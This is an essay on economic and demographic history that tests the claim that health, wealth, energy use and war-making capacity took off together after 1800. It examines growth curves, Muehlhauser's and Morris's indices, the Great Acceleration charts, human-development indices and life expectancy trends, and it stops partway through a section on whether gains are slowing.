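# The civilizational take-off claim: whether health, wealth, energy use and destructive capability have risen together since 1800

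## What the take-off claim says

The take-off claim is that health, income, energy use and military power changed slowly or hardly at all for thousands of years, then all began to rise sharply after about 1800, and that gains in each helped to produce gains in the others. A take-off here means a change from slow or no growth to sustained growth.

Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, charted six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and a score for war-making capacity, which he used as a stand-in for technological power. He concluded that the gains since the industrial revolution were far larger than any earlier fluctuation. He assumed, for convenience, that the industrial revolution was their main cause, but called this "quite plausibly wrong,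 and certainly hard to prove".

That caveat matters, because the take-off claim bundles together several statements that need different evidence. There are five of them:

1. Levels rose far above their earlier range.
2. Growth was exponential or faster.
3. The indicators moved together.
4. They drove one another.
5. The trend continues.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A quantity can rise far above its old range by adding the same amount every decade, which is linear growth, not exponential. Life expectancy may have grown this way, since human lifespan can hardly keep doubling. Two quantities can also both grow exponentially but start a century apart, in which case they did not rise together in any useful sense.

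Two of these trends can also rise together because something else drives both. The economist Simon Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, attributed the whole set of changes that mark modern economic growth to a growing stock of useful knowledge drawn from modern science. If he was right, health and income could have risen together without either doing much to raise the other. Any two series that climb steadily will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so curves that all bend upward in the same century are weak evidence that one caused another.

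Finally, mutual causation would not guarantee that these trends continue. In a feedback loop, a rise in one quantity leads, through others, to a further rise in the first. Such a loop can run for two hundred years and then break when one quantity stops raising the next.

### Kinds of growth

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. In mathematics it means growth at a constant percentage rate, and one equation is enough to set it apart from its neighbours:

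dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the quantity, dy/dt is its growth per year, s is a positive constant that sets the pace, and B determines how growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. This rate stays at s if B is zero and rises as the quantity grows if B is above zero.

| Curve | Value of B | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | The same amount every year | Lengthens |
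| Exponential | 0 | The same percentage every year | Stays fixed |
| Hyperbolic | Above 0 | A percentage that rises with size | Shortens towards zero |
| Logistic | Needs a different equation, with a ceiling | A percentage that falls as the ceiling nears | Lengthens until doubling stops |

A quantity growing at a steady 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. In the hyperbolic case, with B above zero, the equation has the solution y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B), where t is the current date and T is the date at which y becomes infinite, called a finite-time singularity. With B = 1 the solution reduces to y = 1/[s·(T − t)], so y doubles whenever the time left until T halves. A quantity 200 years from T therefore doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25. Its growth rate starts at 0.5% a year and reaches 1%, 2% and 4% after those doublings.

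No population or economy can be infinite, so T is a date by which the equation must have failed, not the date of an event. Hyperbolic growth is one form of superexponential growth, which is growth whose percentage rate rises.

The height of a curve is a poor guide to whether it is exponential or hyperbolic. If the two quantities in the example start at the same size, the exponential one stays ahead for almost the whole period. After 175 years it has grown 32-fold and the hyperbolic one only eightfold. The hyperbolic quantity overtakes it about four years before the singularity. Telling the two apart requires checking whether doubling times shorten, which takes several doublings with reasonably good dates.

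Logistic growth follows the equation dy/dt = s·y·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and s is the starting rate of proportional growth. That rate falls to 99% of s when y reaches 1% of the ceiling, and to half of s when y reaches half the ceiling. The early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential one, so a long run of steady growth does not rule out a ceiling.

### Before and after 1800

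Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) describes how new ideas about growing wheat or raising sheep ended up producing more people, not richer ones. This mechanism is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who set it out at the end of the eighteenth century. Suppose a better plough raises the harvest by a fifth. Better-fed families have more children, or lose fewer of them, so the same land must feed more people. The population stops growing only when it has also risen by about a fifth and income per person is back where it began.

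The Malthusian limit is thus a limit on income per person, and total output could grow for millennia while it held, so it matters which of the two a writer plots. Some early estimates of output also assume that people lived at subsistence. Roodman's estimate of world output in 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, a conventional figure for subsistence in 1990 dollars. When economists calculate output from population in this way, the two series must move together, so their agreement is not evidence about causes.

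Historians usually date the industrial revolution, the shift from farming and handwork towards machines and coal, to between 1760 and 1830 in Britain. Muehlhauser puts the bend in many of the world measures later, between about 1800 and 1880. Some historians use different dates for Britain. Patrick O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, follows the acceleration of output per person and labour productivity from 1763 to 1846. He treats industrialization as a long process with two stages. Farming, coal, naval power and trade first made sustained growth possible in Britain, and new techniques then brought it about. He also argues against using Britain as the model for other countries.

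In *The Take-off in Britain*, Deane and Habakkuk (1963) dated the acceleration to the second half of the eighteenth century but traced some of the changes to earlier centuries. CAGE (2022), a research centre at the University of Warwick, reports two British growth spurts before the industrial revolution, in the second halves of the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries. Growth was therefore not new in 1800, at least in Britain, but its persistence afterwards still needs explaining.

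Part of the answer is the demographic transition, the fall first in death rates and then in birth rates that has accompanied economic development. In a hypothetical country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per thousand people, the population grows by 0.2% a year. If deaths drop to 18 while births stay at 40, growth rises to 2.2% and the population doubles in about 32 years. Once births fall to 20, growth returns to 0.2%. Families then no longer use extra output to raise more children, so income per person can rise.

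World population growth followed roughly this course. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The transition freed income from the Malthusian limit, but it also weakened one possible feedback loop behind the take-off, in which more output supports more people, who produce more ideas and more output.

### From Henry Adams to Rostow

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration of history through coal power in *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, a chapter of his autobiography. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. Part of this came from better engines. By his estimate, the power from each ton had tripled or quadrupled over those sixty years, so the tonnage would have doubled only every fourteen or fifteen years. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower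 of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every decade back to 1835. The result was 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

A fixed ten-year doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. Adams's law describes superexponential growth only if it includes the years before 1820. He had no statistics for those years and assumed the acceleration. He proposed a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, and remarked that the choice "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted".

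Adams recognized that destructive power was part of the trend. He wrote that bombs would double in force and number every ten years as long as the rates held, but he was less sure that they would hold. In one passage he wrote that the law could not relax to suit human convenience. In another he offered several images of how it might end, including a plant reaching its limits of growth, which describes a logistic curve without using the term.

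Walt Rostow, an American economic historian, brought the word "take-off" into economics in 1956, when he wrote of a "take-off into self-sustained growth". In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) made it the third of five stages, after the traditional society and the preconditions for take-off, and before the drive to maturity and the age of high mass consumption. A Rostovian take-off happens in one country rather than across the world. It lasts about two decades, during which a few leading sectors adopt modern techniques and grow fast enough to spur growth in the rest of the economy. Britain's leading sector was cotton textiles, and he dated the start of its take-off to about 1783. In France, Germany and the United States, the leading sector was railways.

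Rostow chose net investment as a measurable sign of take-off, meaning spending on new capital beyond the replacement of what wears out. After take-off, a society could keep this at ten per cent or more a year. Rostow himself called the definition "essentially tautological", and he had a point, because a high investment rate is part of growth and so does little to explain it.

Kuznets criticized Rostow for not specifying what distinguishes modern growth from traditional growth. His own list of features included a high and sustained rise in output per person, usually with a growing population, as well as industrialization, the move to towns and a larger share of output going into capital. He also objected that the national statistics did not show the sudden change Rostow described.

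Later work on Britain, Rostow's first case, supports Kuznets. Broadberry and de Pleijt, in VoxEU's *Capital and economic growth in Britain, 1270–1870*, find that the investment share rose substantially, but far more gradually than Rostow suggested. Domestic investment barely reached 10% of output by the 1860s, some eighty years after his date for the take-off; overseas investment brought the total to 14%. These figures count against an abrupt jump in investment around 1783, but they are consistent with a large rise in income, which can build up from modest growth rates if growth continues.

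Rostow later played down the investment rate in *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, repeating an earlier remark that it was at least as much a result of growth in the leading sectors as a cause of growth. A feedback loop requires causation in both directions, but this also makes the investment rate a poor marker of when the loop began.

Another part of Rostow's theory has held up better. He held that every leading sector slows down after its early burst, so sustained growth depends on bringing in new sectors quickly enough to replace the old ones as they fade. A fairly steady exponential curve for the whole economy can then be the sum of many S-shaped curves for individual sectors.

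### Four readings of the record

Writers who agree that levels rose still disagree about the shape of the rise. Some see a single break, which need not be followed by another of the same size. Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, endorses the statistician Shalizi's view that the great rupture in human life was the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. ("Singularity" here means a historical upheaval, not the date T in the equation above.) DeLong divides the story into a period from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the pattern.

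Following a 1960 calculation about population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, Roodman fits the whole record with a single hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The industrial revolution is then a modest deviation from a much older trend. The economist Robin Hanson instead proposed a series of growth modes, long periods such as the farming era and the industrial era, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. His account allows for a further jump to a faster mode.

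The remaining possibility is that health, income, energy use and military power each follow a separate curve, with its own starting date and perhaps its own ceiling, and that several are now slowing. Population growth has slowed since 1968, and world output has grown more slowly since 1990 than Roodman's model predicts. Rostow's sectors are a reason for caution, because growth can slow in each sector without slowing in the whole economy, as long as new sectors keep appearing.

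All four readings are consistent with a steep rise in the nineteenth century, so that rise is little help in choosing between them. They differ mainly over the centuries before 1700, where the figures are largely conjecture, and over roughly the last fifty years, where the figures are good but cover a short period.

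## Charts that combine several indicators

Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, drew his chart in 2017 to examine how much human well-being differed before and after the industrial revolution, and whether anything else in recorded history had changed it as much. He wanted a benchmark for future developments that might change human life on a similar scale.

He chose his six measures to cover what he saw as the main parts of well-being. Life expectancy stood for physical health, because malnutrition, disease, accidents and violence all lower it. Output per person and extreme poverty covered economic well-being. Energy use, democracy and war-making capacity were meant to measure people's power to live as they wish. War-making capacity is relevant because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and it is practical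 to use because wars are unusually well recorded.

All six lines bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Muehlhauser stressed that the measures could instead have risen and fallen independently. Even the deadliest wars and epidemics had no lasting effect on the lines. By his estimates, average world life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before the industrial revolution. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak.

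### What went into the lines

The lines agree before 1800 partly because of how he drew them. For life expectancy he had scattered regional estimates, all below 45 years and many far lower, so he drew a slowly rising line between 25 and 30. He acknowledged that true figures would dip during catastrophes such as the Black Death. The poverty estimates he used begin in 1820, and he filled in the earlier centuries with another gentle slope. For democracy he used the Polity IV data set, which begins in 1800, when 0.69% of people lived in democracies, and he set every earlier year to zero. Three of the six lines are therefore nearly level before 1800 by assumption. The assumptions are reasonable, but these lines don't provide three independent pieces of evidence that nothing changed.

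Muehlhauser took his figures for energy use and war-making capacity from estimates by the historian Ian Morris (*Social Development*, 2010), which cover only the leading societies of East and West at each date. He guessed that the curve for world average energy use would bend less sharply, since people outside the leading regions presumably used less.

The six measures also overlap, since the number of people in extreme poverty depends heavily on average income, and energy use is closely related to output. Each line has its own vertical axis, so life expectancy, which a little more than doubled, climbs as far up the page as income per person, which rose more than thirtyfold on DeLong's estimates. The chart can therefore show that the measures turned upward at about the same time, but not that they rose by similar amounts.

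Muehlhauser found no usable long-run figures for how people felt about their lives, or for social well-being, such as trust and friendship, so these parts of well-being are missing. He was unsure whether happiness would have followed the same curve. People living today in conditions like those before 1800 report low well-being, but people adapt to their circumstances, and may have done so before 1800.

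He also thought that the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, and he began to compile it. As he read, he changed his mind several times about the likely shape of the line. Serfdom replaced slavery in parts of Europe centuries before 1800, while slavery flourished in the Islamic world. The worldwide movement against slavery started in Britain between about 1800 and 1840. He ran out of time before settling the question, so the chart has no line for slavery. He could plot only what others had counted or estimated, so other things that matter for well-being may not have followed the pattern his six lines share.

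Many of the bends in the chart's six lines came decades after the industrial revolution began in Britain. Muehlhauser assumed, rather than argued, that the revolution caused them. He suggested that they came later because industry took time to spread abroad, and more time to improve ordinary lives. That explanation is plausible, but the chart cannot confirm it.

### The effect of a linear axis

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so almost anything that grows for long enough will appear to take off near the right-hand edge of the chart.

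A quantity that grows at a constant 0.3% a year from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE doubles every 231 years and multiplies almost 8,000-fold. Half of its total rise comes after about 1769, when its last doubling begins, although its growth rate never changes. In 1000 CE, two-thirds of the way across the chart, it has reached only 5% of its final height and still looks flat. The date of the apparent bend depends on where the chart stops. If the same curve ran to 2100, half of its rise would come after about 1869.

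A logarithmic axis removes this effect. Equal distances on it represent equal percentage changes, so growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and a bend means the rate changed.

The scores that Morris compiled make it possible to check whether it did. He wanted to know why the West had come to dominate the world, and for that he needed a measure of what he called social development, meaning a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. He gave each society points for four traits: energy capture per person, organization (for which he used the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. On each trait the leading region in 2000 received 250 points, so the highest possible total was 1,000. These are some of his scores for the leading Western societies:

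| Year | Energy capture | Organization | War-making capacity | Information technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 21.79 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 22.30 |
| 1 CE | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 |
| 1700 | 34.87 | 5.62 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 40.98 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |

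The total score rose about 41-fold between 1000 BCE and 2000 CE. It was 51 in 1800, whereas steady growth of about 0.12% a year over the whole period would have brought it to roughly 708 by then. Growth averaged about 0.03% a year from 1000 BCE to 1800, then 1.2% in the nineteenth century and 1.7% in the twentieth. Growth before 1800 was not continuous, since the West scored slightly lower in 1700 than the Roman Empire had at its height.

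Morris considered his numbers "bound to be wrong", because another scholar would have made different judgments at many points. He thought the error was probably below 10% and certainly below 20%. An error of that size could change whether East or West was ahead in a given century, which was his main concern, but it is too small to explain the difference between 51 and 708.

The weighting matters more for the shape of the curve after 1800. Energy capture supplies more than four-fifths of the Western total in 1800, so the index before that date is close to a chart of energy alone. War-making capacity and information technology add almost nothing to the total in 1800, yet they provide 58% of the rise over the next two centuries. The change around 1800 still appears without them, because energy capture on its own went from very slow growth to about 0.9% a year. The weighting does affect the apparent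 speed-up after 1900, which came from the rapid rise in the scores for war and information. Energy capture grew at nearly the same rate in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the organization score grew more slowly in the twentieth.

The sharp rise came later in the East. Its leading societies scored 49.78 in 1800, almost the same as the West, but only 71.09 in 1900. By 2000 they had reached 564.83. Their score grew by about 0.4% a year in the nineteenth century and 2.1% in the twentieth. A sharp bend soon after 1800 therefore describes the leading Western societies much better than the Eastern ones.

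Morris also warned that his index did not measure moral worth or happiness. Modern Japan scores far above medieval Japan, but he did not conclude that modern Japanese people are luckier or happier. Muehlhauser, not Morris, used the scores as evidence about well-being.

Growth can speed up without a break in the underlying trend. In *Mathematical analysis of historical income per capita distributions*, Nielsen (2016) fitted world output per person with the ratio of two hyperbolic curves, one for output and one for population. The resulting smooth line looks flat for centuries and then steep, but the same equation describes all of it. He concluded that the industrial revolution did not alter the path of income. The growth rate still rises along his curve, which is consistent with the speed-up in the scores above. On his curve, as on Roodman's single curve, the industrial revolution is part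 of a much older trend.

### Acceleration after 1950

A different set of charts shows the sharpest change later, around 1950. A group of Earth scientists led by Will Steffen published these 24 charts of changes since 1750 in 2004, and *The trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues, 2015) extended them to 2010. Twelve show human activity, including population, total output, energy use, water use and fertilizer consumption. The other twelve show the condition of the planet, including carbon dioxide in the air, surface temperature and the loss of tropical forest.

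The group chose 1750 as the starting date to capture the industrial revolution, and expected human effects on the planet to grow from then on. But the most dramatic changes came after about 1950, and the group named the period since then the Great Acceleration. "Almost all graphs show the same pattern," Steffen told the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2015). In the paper, the group more cautiously acknowledged that a sharp mid-century acceleration is less clear in some of the planetary series.

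The linear axis is also a problem here, because a quantity that grew at a steady 1.2% a year from 1750 to 2010 would make half its rise after the mid-1950s. The figures for foreign investment, paper production, motor vehicles, telephones and international tourism all begin in 1948 or later, so five of the twelve charts of human activity cannot show whether growth was slower before the Second World War. The researchers calculated energy use for 1750 to 1849 from population, so those two lines had to agree over that period.

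The planetary charts offer better evidence of unusual levels. Ice cores and air samples show that concentrations of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide are now well above any earlier level in the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, and this finding does not depend on the shape of a curve.

Nielsen (2021), in *The Great Deceleration and proposed alternative interpretation of the Anthropocene*, analysed the same data and found that growth had slowed, in some series just when it was supposed to have sped up. Head, Steffen and colleagues (2022), in *The Great Acceleration is real and provides a quantitative basis*, replied that rapid growth must eventually end, and that its exceptional size is undeniable. Both descriptions can fit one series, because a quantity's yearly increase can rise while its growth rate falls. A quantity of 100 that grows by 3% in a year adds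 3 units; if it later reaches 300 and grows by 2%, it adds 6. Only the growth rate matters for the claim that growth was exponential or faster.

Some of the trends had weakened by 2010. The spread of farmland and other domesticated land had slowed since about 1950, the marine fish catch had stagnated since the late 1980s, and the number of large dams was levelling off. Telephones, by contrast, took off only around 1990. Steffen and colleagues attribute the stagnant fish catch to exhausted stocks and the slowdown in dam building to a shortage of large rivers to dam, whereas the ozone hole stopped growing because governments restricted the chemicals responsible.

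World totals can also rise together for largely unrelated reasons. In 2010 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had 18% of the world's people and 74% of its output, but most of the population growth since 1950 had taken place elsewhere. The population and output curves on a chart of world totals therefore rise together even though the growth they show took place largely in different countries.

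Steffen and colleagues rely on separate research, rather than the timing of the curves, to show that human activity drives the planetary changes. They use the charts to argue that a new geological epoch, the Anthropocene, began in the mid-twentieth century. The Conversation's *The Anthropocene epoch that isn't* reported that an international panel rejected the proposed epoch in March 2024. None of the 24 charts tracks health or weapons, so they cover only part of the take-off claim.

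### Human development and income

In *Augmented human development in the age of globalization* (2021), the economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura combines health, measured by life expectancy, with average years of schooling, output per person and a score for liberal democracy in a single index. The index covers countries with more than 90% of the world's population. He converted each component to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied the four together and took the fourth root. A country with a very low score on one component therefore gets a low total, however well it does on the others.

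The world index rose from 0.077 in 1870 to 0.409 in 2015, a 5.3-fold increase. It grew by about 0.9% a year up to 1913, then by 1.4% a year from 1913 to 1960, before slowing to 1.1% a year from 1960 to 2015. The figures begin in 1870, so they cannot show whether growth sped up around 1800.

Part of the increase in the index comes from its formula. Prados de la Escosura gave more weight to gains at high levels, so a rise in life expectancy from 70 to 80 adds more than five times as much to his health component as a rise from 30 to 40. He argued that longer lives have also been healthier at each age, though his data on this begin only in 1990. The United Nations formula treats the two rises as equal. When he applied it to the same four components, the index rose 4.2-fold instead of 5.3-fold. Growth was fastest between 1913 and 1960 under both formulas.

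The most important result for the take-off claim is that human development and output per person rose together from 1870 to 2015, but not decade by decade. Their average growth rates over the whole period were similar, at 1.4% a year for human development and 1.6% for output per person. Between 1914 and 1950, while world trade broke down, growth in output per person slowed. Human development, measured without its income component, still made large gains, mainly because people lived longer and spent more time at school. After 1950, output per person became the faster-growing of the two. This timing is hard to explain if rising income was the main and immediate cause of better health.

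Prados de la Escosura compared western Europe, Japan and the countries settled mainly from Europe with the rest of the world. In 1870 income per person in the rest of the world was nearly a third of the richer group's, and by 2000 it was less than 15%. Yet the rest of the world's score for human development rose from about a quarter of the richer group's in 1913 to about half in 2015. For most of the twentieth century, then, these countries were falling behind in income while they were catching up in health, schooling and political freedom taken together.

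Democracy rose less steadily than the other three components. The world score fell in the 1930s and again between 1960 and 1975, and rose most after the Second World War and after communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe. On a chart that runs over three thousand years, the declines are too brief to see, and the score appears only to rise.

### Whether life was flat before 1800

The long flat stretch before 1800 may also be misleading. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Holden Karnofsky agreed that life has improved greatly over the past two centuries but doubted that it had stayed the same until then. He reviewed the evidence from about 10,000 BCE onward, when farming began to spread, and divided it into three periods.

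His best guess is that farming made life worse for the average person. He thinks at least half of all people had earlier lived in nomadic groups with little formal rank. Farming tied people to one place, usually under permanent rulers and often alongside slavery, and deaths from violence may have roughly doubled. He found no clear benefit to offset these losses. Adult height did not increase, and about as many children died as before. He based much of this on studies of recent hunter-gatherers, who may not resemble people of the distant past.

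Karnofsky called the next stretch, up to about 1300 CE, the "mystery period". It is too recent for comparisons with hunter-gatherers and too early for systematic records. Incomes appear to have risen at some point before 1 CE and then stalled for a thousand years, but he could find no matching trend in height, child mortality, slavery or violence. After 1300, conditions improved, at least in Europe. Recorded homicide rates fell steeply, incomes grew, and from the seventeenth century governments began to ban torture.

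Power may have grown without improving well-being between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The Western score on the Morris index rose about eightfold, but average height and the chance of surviving childhood do not seem to have increased. If so, greater command over energy and larger cities did not by themselves improve health, and the joint rise after 1800 needs a further explanation.

Karnofsky held these views tentatively. Of the sixteen aspects of life in his summary table, he marked the trend for eight as unknown, including mental health, friendship and how people rate their own lives. Evidence on life expectancy could also change his mind. Some studies of ancient skeletons put life expectancy before farming near 20 years, while studies of recent hunter-gatherers suggest about 35, much the same as in eighteenth-century Sweden. If the lower figure were right, he would be inclined to conclude that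 health had been improving slowly through almost all of history.

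## Length of life since 1800

Life expectancy at birth is the average age a newborn would reach if the death rates of one particular year applied throughout life. It is not a forecast. If death rates keep falling, babies born in 2024 will live longer, on average, than the 2024 figure. A famine or epidemic lowers the figure sharply, but it recovers once the crisis passes.

World figures for years before 1950 depend heavily on the historian James Riley's *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001* (2005), which draws on more than 700 sources. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* joins his regional estimates to United Nations figures from 1950 onward. The table below takes its figures for 1800 and 2000 from *A Global Revolution in Life Expectancy*, the introduction to Riley's 2001 book *Rising Life Expectancy*. Its 1950 figure is the UN's, as given in Statistics Times' *Demographics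 of World* (2026), and the most recent UN estimate comes from UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024*.

| Year | World life expectancy | Years gained per year since the previous date | Percentage growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 30 at most | | | Riley |
| 1900 | 32 | Under 0.1 | About 0.1% | Our World in Data |
| 1950 | 46.4 | 0.3 | 0.7% | Statistics Times |
| 2000 | Nearly 67 | 0.4 | 0.7% | Riley |
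| 2024 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 0.4% | UN DESA |

Life expectancy has clearly risen far above its pre-industrial range. The gain from 1800 to 2000 is close to Muehlhauser's figure of 36 years. His pre-industrial range of 25 to 30 years is for the world average, and some populations fell well outside it. A Max Planck Institute table, *Estimates of life expectancy in various high mortality populations*, lists 35.6 years for men and 38.5 for women in Sweden in the 1750s, but only about 17 for enslaved people in Trinidad a few decades later.

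The table shows life expectancy growing by about 0.7% a year in both halves of the twentieth century, which looks exponential. After 2000 the rate fell by about half. If it had held, the world average would now be nearly 80. The earlier steadiness was partly a result of averaging across countries, because few had made large gains by 1900 and the rest joined them over the following century. Another doubling would bring the average to almost 150 years.

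Life expectancy estimates for 1800 are so uncertain that Our World in Data's *Twice as long* leaves individual countries' figures off its map, though it states with fair confidence that no country was much above 40 years. Modern figures have gaps too. The UN drew on 1,910 censuses, but for 23 of its 237 countries and areas the latest available census predates 2009. Errors of a year or two would not change the overall picture, but they can affect whether gains appear to have slowed over a single decade.

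### Child deaths and later gains

In 1800 about 43 of every 100 children died before their fifth birthday, and by 2023 fewer than 4 did, according to DataHub's *A History of Global Living Conditions*. When so many children die, life expectancy is a poor guide to how long adults live. If life expectancy was 30 and the children who died before five lived for one year on average, the survivors lived to about 52 on average. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 76.

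Of the total gain of about 43 years, falling child mortality accounts for roughly 20 to 29 years and longer lives after the age of five account for the rest. The split depends on which change is counted first. If child deaths had fallen to 4 in 100 while the survivors still lived to 52, life expectancy would have risen from 30 to 50, a gain of 20 years. If the survivors had instead lived to 76 while 43 in 100 children still died, it would have reached only 44, leaving 29 years to come from the fall in child deaths.

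Records from England and Wales show directly that life expectancy has risen at later ages. Roser (2020) reports in *It’s not just about child mortality, life expectancy increased at all ages* that a five-year-old could expect to live to 55 in 1841 and can expect to live to 82 today. For a 50-year-old, the expected age at death rose from 71 to 83.

The University of Southern Denmark's *Longevity revolution* attributes most of the gain in length of life before the 1950s to progress against infectious diseases, which killed many infants, children and young adults, and most of the gain since then to progress against chronic diseases in later life. Worldwide, the chance that a 65-year-old would reach 80 rose from 41% in 1973 to 61% in 2023, according to *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*.

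### A straight line from 1840

The world average mixes countries that began to improve at very different times. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, instead followed the highest national life expectancy in each year, which had risen by three months a year for 160 years. The record for women began at 45 in Sweden in 1840, and Japanese women now live to more than 85 on average, according to the University of Cambridge. The record for men rose slightly more slowly, but also in a nearly straight line.

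The percentage growth rate roughly halved along this line, since a gain of a quarter of a year is 0.56% of 45 years but only 0.29% of 85. The line rose steadily through the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries and did not jump when antibiotics or other major treatments arrived.

Choosing the leading country each year makes the line smoother than any one country's history, because another country takes the lead when one falters. Oeppen and Vaupel used this to argue against a ceiling on life expectancy, since a country whose gains level off may simply have lost the lead. Others questioned how straight the line was. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, published by the French demographic institute INED, finds that gains were slower while countries were reducing deaths from heart disease than while they were overcoming infections.

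### Why the choice of measure changes the shape

Death rates can fall exponentially while life expectancy rises in a straight line. Among adults, the risk of dying grows by roughly 10% with each year of age, a pattern known as Gompertz's law. If death rates at every age fall by about 10%, a 61-year-old faces the risk that a 60-year-old faced before. The same applies at every other adult age, so people die about one year later on average. A 1% fall adds about 0.1 years.

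If death rates fall by a proportion r each year, and rise with age by a proportion b for each year of age, then

yearly gain in life expectancy ≈ r/b

With r = 0.025 and b = 0.10, the gain is 0.25 years per year, the pace that Oeppen and Vaupel found. The following example starts from a life expectancy of 60:

| Years elapsed | Death rates (start = 100) | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
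| 28 | 50 | 67 |
| 56 | 25 | 74 |
| 84 | 12 | 81 |

Each halving of death rates adds the same seven years to length of life. The same improvement in health therefore appears as an exponential decline in the middle column and a straight line in the right-hand column. Anyone comparing health with income has to say which measure of health they mean, because health can improve at a constant percentage rate when measured by death rates but improves by a constant amount when measured by length of life.

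The example leaves out child deaths. When 43 in 100 children died before five, a 10% fall in that number saved about 4 children in every 100, who gained an average of about 50 years of life. This raised life expectancy by about 2.2 years. When only 4 in 100 die, a 10% fall adds about 0.3 years. Life expectancy gains must therefore slow as child deaths become rare, unless death rates at older ages begin to fall faster. Death rates at older ages did fall faster in the later twentieth century, which helped keep the line of record life expectancy straight.

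### Timing compared with income

Life expectancy rose much less than income in the nineteenth century. DeLong's estimates, which Muehlhauser used for his chart, show world output per person more than tripling between 1800 and 1900. World life expectancy rose by only a few years in that time. In the twentieth century, output per person grew nearly tenfold and life expectancy doubled.

Britain, the first country to industrialize, had a similar delay. Output per person had been accelerating since the later eighteenth century, yet life expectancy in England and Wales was still about 40 in the 1840s, and historians generally find little improvement between the 1820s and the 1860s. The large industrial towns were much deadlier than the countryside, a difference historians call the urban penalty. Life expectancy in Liverpool and Manchester was below 30 in the 1840s. Crowded housing and sewage-contaminated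 water spread infections faster than higher wages could offset them.

Migration to towns can hold down average life expectancy nationally even if conditions get no worse in either town or country. In a hypothetical country where rural people live to 45 on average and townspeople to 30, moving from 20% urban to 50% urban cuts the national average from 42 to 37.5. Life expectancy would have to rise by 4.5 years in both town and country to keep the average at 42.

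Height is another check, since poor food and illness in childhood stunt growth. Economic historians using military records have found that average height fell among men born in Britain in parts of the early nineteenth century. In the United States it fell by several centimetres among men born from about 1830 onward, while income per person was rising. American historians call this the antebellum puzzle. The evidence is disputed, because armies of volunteers are not a random sample. If better-paid civilian work drew taller men away from the army, recruits would have become shorter even if the population had not. The evidence suggests that life expectancy stalled more than it fell. *The rise and fall of diseases*, a history of European health since about 1700, finds that one disease often replaced another, but life expectancy seldom declined, even temporarily.

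In the poorer countries, by contrast, health often improved before incomes had risen much. Riley (2005) found in *The Timing and Pace of Health Transitions around the World* that most countries had a life expectancy between 25 and 35 when their gains began, and that those that started later improved faster. Antibiotics and modern vaccines cannot fully explain the faster pace, although it is usually attributed to Western medicine. Riley also found rapid gains between 1920 and 1950, largely before either was available. Those decades include the period of slow income growth and rising human development that Prados de la Escosura identified.

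In 1950 life expectancy was about 72 in Norway, 36 in Africa as a whole and 26 in Mali. Africa's figure is now 64.4, according to the UN projections in INED's *All countries*. That is a gain of about 0.37 years per year, about 1.5 times the rate of the record line. Between 1973 and 2023, countries now classed as low-income gained almost 20 years, while high-income countries gained less than 10. The world average in 2019 was 72.6, slightly above Norway's in 1950, which was then the highest in the world.

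Health and income both rose a great deal over two centuries, but they often rose fastest at different times and in different places. This is evidence that they did not move closely together. Income could still have improved health after a delay, since a rich country can pay for sewers and clean water decades after its factories open.

### Whether the gains are slowing

Forecasts of a maximum life expectancy have repeatedly been too low. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the maximum below 65, though life expectancy in New Zealand had already passed that age. On average, such forecasts were exceeded less than five years after publication, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*.

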